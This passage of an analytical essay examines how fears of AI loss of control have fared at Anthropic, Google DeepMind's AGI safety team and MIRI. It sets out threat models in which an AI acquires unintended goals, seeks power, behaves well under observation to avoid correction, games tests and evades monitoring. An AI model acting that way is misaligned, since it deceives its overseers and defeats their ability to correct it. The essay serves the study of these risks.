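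Selective exit has also been too small to matter much so far. Anthropic reported "regrettable attrition" of 1% for the year to September 2026, which would be at most about 50 people. Even if all of them had held the founding threat model, their departure would barely have changed the share of the 5,300 employees who hold it. But the company decides which departures it regrets, so the figure may leave out dissenters whose departures managers welcomed. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but he gave no concrete examples.

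Displacement is harder to rule out. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Outsiders can't tell whether that share had fallen without earlier figures, and some safety research needs little computing power. Still, a low share is hard to reconcile with the statement by Anthropic's head of alignment science that the company has no plan. The transfers announced in November, perhaps 3% of all staff, moved resources toward safety work.

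Commercial pressure better explains the February change. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and it had committed to spending about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years. Zvi cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts. A company with such obligations has to keep selling competitive models, so an unconditional promise to stop training becomes more dangerous to it every year. Hiring adds to the pressure indirectly, because thousands of employees now own shares that could lose much of their value in a long pause.

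The later decisions are better explained by updating on evidence. Amodei described which observations had changed his mind, and Anthropic then accepted delays that it would not have chosen under commercial pressure alone. The founders probably also found the competitive argument for weakening the promise more convincing because it was convenient. Evidence and convenience both influenced the same seven people, and neither they nor outsiders can easily separate the two effects.

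Staff views may matter more once the founders leave. If the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share. Trustees would then have most of the control over the board. No rule requires them to share the founding threat model, and they would probably choose at least some future leaders from employees hired during Anthropic's fastest growth.

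## Google DeepMind, a safety team inside a large company

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, four years after starting it, so they have long lacked the corporate control that Anthropic's founders still have. Their fear of losing control of AI persists most clearly in one small team that chooses its own recruits. The team's threat model has changed little since 2022, although Google's official documents now list loss of control alongside other dangers. Team members have added tests and monitoring to Google's Gemini models, but there is much less evidence that their views determine when Google releases those models.

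### What the founders believed

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Of the three, Legg left the clearest record of concern about AI safety. In Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, preserved on a fan wiki, he lists the safety of advanced AI among his interests, alongside neural networks and cognitive bias in financial markets.

Legg was more specific in a 2011 interview for *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He thought the chance that human-level AI would quickly lead to extinction might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He did not think the danger was remote, since at the end of that year his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028.

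Hassabis seems to have shared the concern. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that it was one of Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind. Shah joined years later, so his account is secondhand, but Hassabis and Legg both signed a 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. By contrast, Suleyman, who had worked in social policy, complained in 2015 that stories about killer robots dominated the discussion, and he described AI as a tool whose abilities people would limit.

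In 2010, a researcher who talked about human-level AI risked looking foolish, so the founders had little to gain by saying they had this fear. That makes the fear a good candidate for a founder imprint.

### A sale, a failed bid for independence and a merger

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, the founders reportedly got Google to agree to have an ethics board oversee the technology and not to put it to military use. The sale gave DeepMind far more money and computing power but left the founders dependent on Google to keep its word. Google never published the board's membership. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, and in February 2025 Google dropped a company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Some staff evidently still cared about the condition on military use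 after it had stopped guiding the company. This is an example of displacement, though the displaced concern was about misuse.

DeepMind started a technical AGI safety team in 2016. Its leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. If the talks had succeeded, DeepMind might have had something like Anthropic's trust, but the founders' influence continued to depend on their standing within Google.

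In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him authority over Google's most advanced models and made a laboratory built for long-term research responsible for a major product. It also brought in many researchers from Google Brain, which had not been founded on comparable fears about AI.

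The merger may have diluted the founding view, but no survey has measured by how much, and DeepMind's staff never all held that view even before the merger. Shah has described colleagues who came for interesting machine learning work and rarely thought about AGI until rapid progress made it feel real to them. Apparently, some of the persuasion that the share model attributes to colleagues can come from events instead.

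### How eight researchers rated 43 arguments for doom

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published 43 numbered arguments for why advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team, speaking only for themselves, rated each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", and the team posted the results that August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

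The respondents agreed most with nine of the arguments. They mostly accepted that AI would not stop at human ability, that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training a system on a precise objective would not necessarily make that objective its goal. They also thought that a system that reasons about how to achieve its goals would naturally tend to resist correction. One respondent strongly agreed with the point about human ability and suspected it was a major point of disagreement with the wider machine learning community.

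The team disagreed most with four of Yudkowsky's arguments, which were mainly about what to do. Yudkowsky argued that someone would have to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. The team agreed that the period of acute danger had to end, but most members doubted that this required one drastic step by a small group. One member preferred to use AI to explain the risks, improve regulation and speed up alignment research. The team also rejected the claim that a world likely to survive would already have the kind of plan Yudkowsky had in mind.

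The team was divided on another 16 arguments, including whether companies and governments could cooperate to avoid building AGI and whether weaker, specialized AI could be enough to prevent disaster. One member, citing the inadequacy of current tools, agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody knows how to put a particular goal inside a system or verify that it is there. Two mostly disagreed because interpretability might solve the problem.

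Several of these disputes were about timing. If abilities grow smoothly, researchers can find problems in weaker systems and fix them before they become dangerous. The team also disagreed about whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became good at deception.

People often agreed with a statement but doubted that it added much to the danger, and the team acknowledged that a single rating could not capture both opinions. Some respondents also rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's full arguments. Victoria Krakovna, who ran the exercise, had not repeated it but later guessed that the pattern still held or had moved somewhat towards disagreement.

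### The threat model the team settled on

That autumn, members of the team reviewed the best-known accounts of how AI with the wrong goals could cause an existential catastrophe. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. Joseph Carlsmith, for example, divided the argument into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied their probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers found this useful for locating disagreements, but objected that Carlsmith did not explain how anyone would come to build AI with the wrong goals, and that multiplying many uncertain claims might make the estimate too low.

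In his own account, Shah compared training to a search that starts with a random program, makes a small random change, keeps the change if the program scores better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Planning helps with almost any task, so on hard enough tasks the search should favour programs that predict the consequences of different plans and choose the best, though what they end up planning for is a separate question.

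*Clarifying AI X-risk* sorted these accounts by two possible causes. In specification gaming, the training feedback is wrong. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with them. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is right, but the system learns a different goal that also fits it. If a game always places a coin at the right-hand end of the level, a player trained to collect coins may learn to run right, and keep doing so competently after someone moves the coin. Five of the accounts combined both causes with a system that seeks power.

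The team then looked for an account that its members could all find plausible. They asked which route would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause a catastrophe, so their answer does not reveal how likely they thought one was. It runs as follows:

1. Developers reach AGI by scaling up existing kinds of model and training them on human feedback, without many more fundamental innovations.
2. Through both causes, but slightly more through goal misgeneralization, a system acquires a goal its designers did not intend.
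3. The system makes plans to achieve that goal and seeks power along the way.
4. It behaves well under observation to avoid correction, and interpretability is too hard to expose it.
5. Important people do not understand the early warnings, and society responds inadequately.

This is close to the standard loss-of-control threat model. In a later comment, a team member still endorsed it but was unsure how likely the fourth step was in language models.

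### Growth and the choice of recruits

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in size. It then had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who is counted, in a company of several thousand. The September 2025 public count of 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind was therefore probably too low.

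Growth at this pace could have changed the team's outlook. In a hypothetical case, 90% of members start with the founding view, and each year a tenth of the team leaves but its size still grows by a net 38%. If only half of the recruits hold the view and nobody persuades the rest, the share of members who hold it falls to 67% in two years. This result depends heavily on whom the team hires.

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah put "mission alignment" first among the qualities they want. They say team members are convinced that AGI might come soon, that it poses unprecedented and potentially existential risks, and that they have a responsibility to act. Applicants without relevant experience have to explain why they want to move into safety work. These criteria address the danger of AGI more directly than the reported questions in Anthropic's culture interview do.

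Engineering skill has also become more important. Shah told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed people who would make obvious safety improvements instead of seeking an ideal solution and writing a paper about it. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists as requirements a degree or equivalent experience, three years in software or machine learning, and experience working with research teams. The team could face the same trade-off as a larger laboratory if belief and engineering skill conflict. Its modest size has probably helped it avoid this so far. Shah said in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, and he and Farquhar gave no new growth figures in their 2026 summary.

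### From one danger to four

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm, which they define as harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. They consider it plausible that AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. They divide the risks into four areas according to what prevention would require:

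- Misuse, when a user deliberately instructs a system to cause harm.
- Misalignment, when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, when a system causes harm without knowing that it will, such as overloading a power line that needs maintenance.
- Structural risks, when harm arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems and no single one is at fault.

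The 2022 threat model falls almost entirely under misalignment, which the paper defines broadly enough to include deception and active loss of control. Under the proposed defence, developers first try to train a system with the intended goals, using other AI systems to help people judge work they could not assess alone. In case that fails, they also limit the system's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a spy.

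The main addition is misuse, which the paper gives as much prominence as misalignment. The paper leaves out mistakes because ordinary testing should make severe ones unlikely. It also leaves out structural risks, on the grounds that each needs its own solution and often new institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from its most advanced models, developed in the opposite direction. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it links safeguards to levels of model capability. The first version focused on misuse. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that with the second version, Google became the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework.

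| Document | Loss of control | Misuse | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's threat model, 2022 | Whole subject | Outside the review | Little analysis of interacting systems |
| Framework 1, 2024 | No separate section | Main focus | |
| Framework 2, 2025 | New section | Clearer safeguards | |
| April 2025 paper | One of two main subjects | One of two main subjects | Mistakes and structural risks described but set aside |
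| Framework 3, 2025 | Still included | Harmful manipulation added | |
| Framework 3.1, by July 2026 | Still included | Still included | Tracking of less severe risks added |

The best explanation for the comparison is that the team kept its view while the company's list of dangers grew. The technical account of how a system might acquire the wrong goal and hide it remains, as do many of the people. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) names eight authors for the consensus threat model, and five of them also signed the 2025 paper, as did Legg. Misuse did not replace loss of control, and the framework's second version suggests that the team brought its own concern into company policy.

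The 2025 paper also recasts some of the earlier threat model for a company audience. The 2022 model predicted that important people would misunderstand the warnings, whereas the 2025 paper calls for common standards and largely leaves governance aside. It acknowledges that competition could weaken safety but treats this as a problem for wider society. That limit is reasonable for a technical paper, but it also lets Google avoid discussing its own part in the race.

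Shah's optimism may be a more important change, but it is not clear that he has changed his mind. He told Wiblin that he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to work on but sees no compelling argument that it will happen by default. One of his reasons is that companies train models on tasks lasting a week at most, which should teach the models to pursue quick rewards instead of ambitious long-term goals. Wiblin objected that success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Shah's position is compatible with the 2022 threat model, which described the most likely route to catastrophe without giving it a probability.

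The team has changed its approach to research. It used to avoid Gemini's everyday problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. By 2026 its members thought that progress on current models would carry over to the systems that would soon speed up AI research, because the two were similar enough. The change looks like a response to evidence, although it also makes the team's work more useful to Google's product teams. The team has kept some long-term projects, including research on supervising AI systems more capable than people.

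### What reaches a Gemini launch

The team has support from senior leaders. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Legg leads an AGI Safety Council, and in 2024 he was also the team's executive sponsor. The team helps assess new models, and the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro drew on the team's tests of whether a model could understand its own situation and evade monitoring. The team's researchers have also helped build tools that detect misuse from a model's internal activity, and systems that monitor AI agents working inside Google.

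Shah told Wiblin that Google runs safety tests before every launch and will hold back a model if the results are bad enough. As examples, he cited tests of whether a model would help write a suicide note or incite violence. Those tests matter, but they do not address the founding threat model. He thinks the safety community overemphasizes testing for dangerous capabilities before each release, since abilities tend to grow predictably from one model to the next.

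He also advises outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic" instead of hostile. Gemini is a single model that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, from speaking many languages to running quickly, and a safety improvement can unexpectedly interfere with another requirement. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, and busy colleagues need to know exactly what to do and why it won't harm their own goals. If this is accurate, the team mostly has to negotiate for what it wants. Shah insists that the company does care, citing the money it has spent for years on a team it did not need.

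The framework gives the team limited help in those negotiations. In 2024 Shah and colleagues agreed that it contained no commitments, but replied that the science was too young for them and that what mattered was whether the work got done. One critic answered that promising to draw up an unspecified plan once a model reaches a warning level provides no safety baseline.

Shah still opposes firm commitments. He told Wiblin that researchers once wanted to add alignment papers to training data so that models could help with safety work. Many now want to remove such papers, because a model might learn from them how to act like a malicious AI or evade safeguards, so a binding promise to add them would have backfired. This is a good argument against fixing research methods in advance, but a weaker one against promising to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, since that promise would leave the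 methods open.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that the April 2025 paper was an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed". That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it had tested the model rigorously and shared it with outside evaluators. The late publication suggests that Google put the launch date ahead of letting outsiders check the tests, though it does not show that the tests were poor.

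None of this evidence shows the team stopping a release because it feared losing control of a model. Farquhar and Shah expect the team's monitoring to become necessary for running AI agents safely in the near future. If it does, the team's influence may grow, because Google would find it harder to remove a safeguard its agents depended on than to overrule a researcher's warning.

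## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder reversed the founding aim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never hired hundreds of engineers from mainstream machine learning, so it is a useful comparison for the three large AI companies. It also started with a different aim. Its founders did not think AI was dangerous and wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within about three years one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had concluded that the plan would have killed everyone, and the threat model now associated with MIRI replaced the original aim. MIRI has since moved from research to demanding a worldwide halt. It says the evidence forced this change, while critics have long complained that the group had too little outside correction.

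### From building AI to fearing it

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explains that the founders were in a hurry because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

The institute's tax forms suggest more caution. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, they gave its purpose in 2000–2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for people. But this concern appeared in the official wording before it changed the institute's plans. In the essay republished as Read the Sequences' *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2001 he treated friendliness as a contingency plan in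 case his theory of morality was wrong. He still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money, and that July it launched a programming language, Flare, for the purpose.

Yudkowsky thinks he changed course slowly because he admitted his mistake in small steps. Each time he raised the probability that he had been wrong, he also found new arguments for the same strategy, so he never had to rethink it from the beginning.

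In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traces the decisive step to a comparison. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and working on a science fiction story about a physical effect that brings about a chosen outcome without any thought. He asked what natural selection, human intelligence and the imaginary effect had in common, and decided that each narrows the future to a small range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Those outcomes need not be good, so a very intelligent AI would steer towards whatever its goals specified. He then concluded that a design he had proposed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity while turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

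Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he decided to stop. Researchers who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status, he writes, because others in the field respected only people who had code or were about to write some. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

Yudkowsky wrote this account mostly from memory about six years later, and warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. One reader who remembered the period thought the change had mostly happened about a year earlier.

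If the account is roughly right, Yudkowsky changed his mind in response to an argument, since no AI system had yet done anything alarming. He used his position to overturn the original strategy, whereas Boeker's research suggests that founders who stay tend to preserve it. Changing course was fairly easy because the institute had no product or investors and had accepted donations only since April 2001.

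Part of the founding outlook survived. Yudkowsky still believed that superhuman AI would decide humanity's future and could make it far better. In 2008 the institute was funding OpenCog, an attempt to build general AI, and its formal mission for 2013–2015 allowed it to build a superhuman system itself "as necessary". Even the 2024 update says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

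### The search for a technical solution

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built a community. It ran an annual conference, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website about reasoning that became one of the institute's main sources of recruits. In 2013 the institute took its present name and shifted its focus to mathematical research.

*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* records that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote MIRI's first technical agenda. In simple models of rational choice, the agent stands outside its environment, like a chess player looking at a board. A real AI would be a small part of the world it was reasoning about, and would have to reason about itself. MIRI wanted mathematics that could describe such an agent. One result, logical induction, concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or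 disproved.

With these results, MIRI aimed for "deconfusion", which *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) defines as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It did not expect them to provide instructions for building a safe AI. Yudkowsky compared the state of alignment research to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered Newtonian mechanics.

In 2017 MIRI added a more practical programme. Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, which makes a huge number of small adjustments to a system but leaves even them unsure how it works. MIRI looked for an equally general alternative that would be transparent from the start. This work involved building software to test ideas, so MIRI could use engineers from various backgrounds. Previously it had known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician. It relaxed its requirement that recruits share its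 taste in research, though it still wanted a fairly close match. It also decided to keep most new results private by default.

This was probably MIRI's best opportunity to dilute its own views, but it hired very few people. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Longterm Wiki lists about 42 employees in total but doesn't give a year. During 2026, Anthropic took less than four days on average to grow by about 42 people.

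In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or moved to different experiments. A lack of money does not seem to have been the problem, since MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and had enough support to skip its winter fundraiser.

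### From research to a call for a halt

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, gave two main reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a United States Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

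MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from careless or malicious users. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

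The announcement included a dissent from a staff member who thought research was MIRI's greater strength. This person expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI then reorganized around the new priorities. A member of its communications team told Roko, an Effective Altruism Forum user, that MIRI had created teams for communications and technical governance and was doing much less alignment research than before.

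In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's. A central part of their argument is that training a system to do one thing can give it quite different goals. Soares had made the same point in 2018 with the example of evolution, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who use birth control.

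At the start of 2026, MIRI was still calling for an international halt. That autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also asked for limits on progress, which made MIRI's position less unusual.

### Has its view hardened?

MIRI's position looks harder in 2024 than in 2018 on three possible measures, though none is entirely reliable.

| Measure | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of catastrophe | AGI is a likely cause, but solving enough of the problem in time is "very possible" | Extinction-level catastrophe is "extremely likely" unless governments suspend frontier research |
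| Policy | Mostly leave politics to others | An international halt |
| AI companies | Give future developers a clearer understanding of alignment | Stop them from developing more powerful AI |

The 2024 probability, from MIRI (2024), is conditional on governments doing nothing, so it is not directly comparable with an overall estimate. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the median among five MIRI staff was 70% for a drastic loss of future value. EA Crux Project, a secondary source, puts Yudkowsky's own probability of doom above 90% in 2024. The few available figures cover different people and outcomes, so they cannot establish a rise in estimated risk.

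Since about 2003 Yudkowsky has believed that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be fatal. Judging by the wording of its statements, MIRI's account of that danger changed little between 2018 and 2024. It mainly lost confidence that anyone would learn to give an AI the right goals in time.

The change in policy demands is clearer, but greater fear does not fully explain it. MIRI asked for more partly because it thought governments had become more likely to listen. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* describes growing pessimism about alignment but relatively more hope for agreements between governments, and its January update said the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. In 2001, Yudkowsky had been repeating arguments that governments could hardly control a new technology.

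There is less evidence about cooperation with AI companies. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, published work with three DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg. Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI before joining Anthropic, reviewed 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe, most of them closer to mainstream methods than MIRI's own. By 2024 MIRI was campaigning to stop the companies' main work, though that doesn't rule out talking to them.

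### Evidence or isolation

MIRI says events confirmed its view because AI improved quickly, MIRI's own research failed, and other researchers mostly either worked on problems it considered irrelevant or assumed away the hardest part.

Legg objected to MIRI's approach in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that anyone trying to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a small group that restricted its own methods was unlikely to finish first or affect the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that making an AI friendly was part of designing it, and that researchers had to ignore their rivals to see what the problem required. Legg was right that MIRI would be too slow, as Soares effectively conceded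 in 2020. But if less careful developers are going to finish first, MIRI also has reason to be alarmed.

Other critics doubted that anyone could check the institute's claims. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, an early post that used the initials of the institute's former name, questioned whether its arguments had enough empirical support to justify the action it called for. The writer could not distinguish those arguments from consistent fiction, and asked why Yudkowsky seemed to be the only fairly well-known person who had noticed the danger. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He said it had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test itself by achieving things outsiders could judge.

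MIRI's later secrecy made this problem worse, because outsiders could not look for errors in research they had not seen. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, acknowledged that MIRI might look from outside like a group "sitting reclusively off by itself" and staring at basic concepts. She supported the work because she thought deconfusion was essential.

In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's prediction that one AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Caplan (2016), another economist, agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would not automatically be "nice" but sided with Hanson on how fast it would improve, which affects how much time people would have to correct mistakes. According to Longterm Wiki, Yudkowsky believes that events went even further in his direction than he had predicted, while an analysis on LessWrong concluded that Hanson's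 specific predictions had probably done slightly better. The analysis appeared on the site Yudkowsky founded, which suggests that his community could still criticize him.

The DeepMind researchers who rated Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022 shared much of MIRI's threat model, so isolation does not explain all of it. The critics' objection applies more strongly to MIRI's confidence that other approaches will fail. In 2020 its leaders wrote that they had lost faith in their own programme but were no less pessimistic about the alternatives. These views were consistent, since one method's failure does not make another work. But misjudging which research would succeed should have made them somewhat less certain that the alternatives would fail.

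MIRI shows that a strong view can last for two decades in an organization that stays small, but its size may not be the reason. It recruited many people through a website that Yudkowsky had filled with his own arguments, and for years it required recruits to share its taste in research. In the share model, selection that strict can preserve a view at any rate of growth. Staying small may have made such careful selection possible, but MIRI also kept its founder and relied on donations, and one case is not enough to separate these causes.

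MIRI's turn to public campaigning could change the conditions that preserved its view. It now needs people who understand law, government and the media, and they are less likely than earlier hires to have spent years on LessWrong. One reader of the 2024 announcement warned that movements that seek converts usually drift from their original mission.
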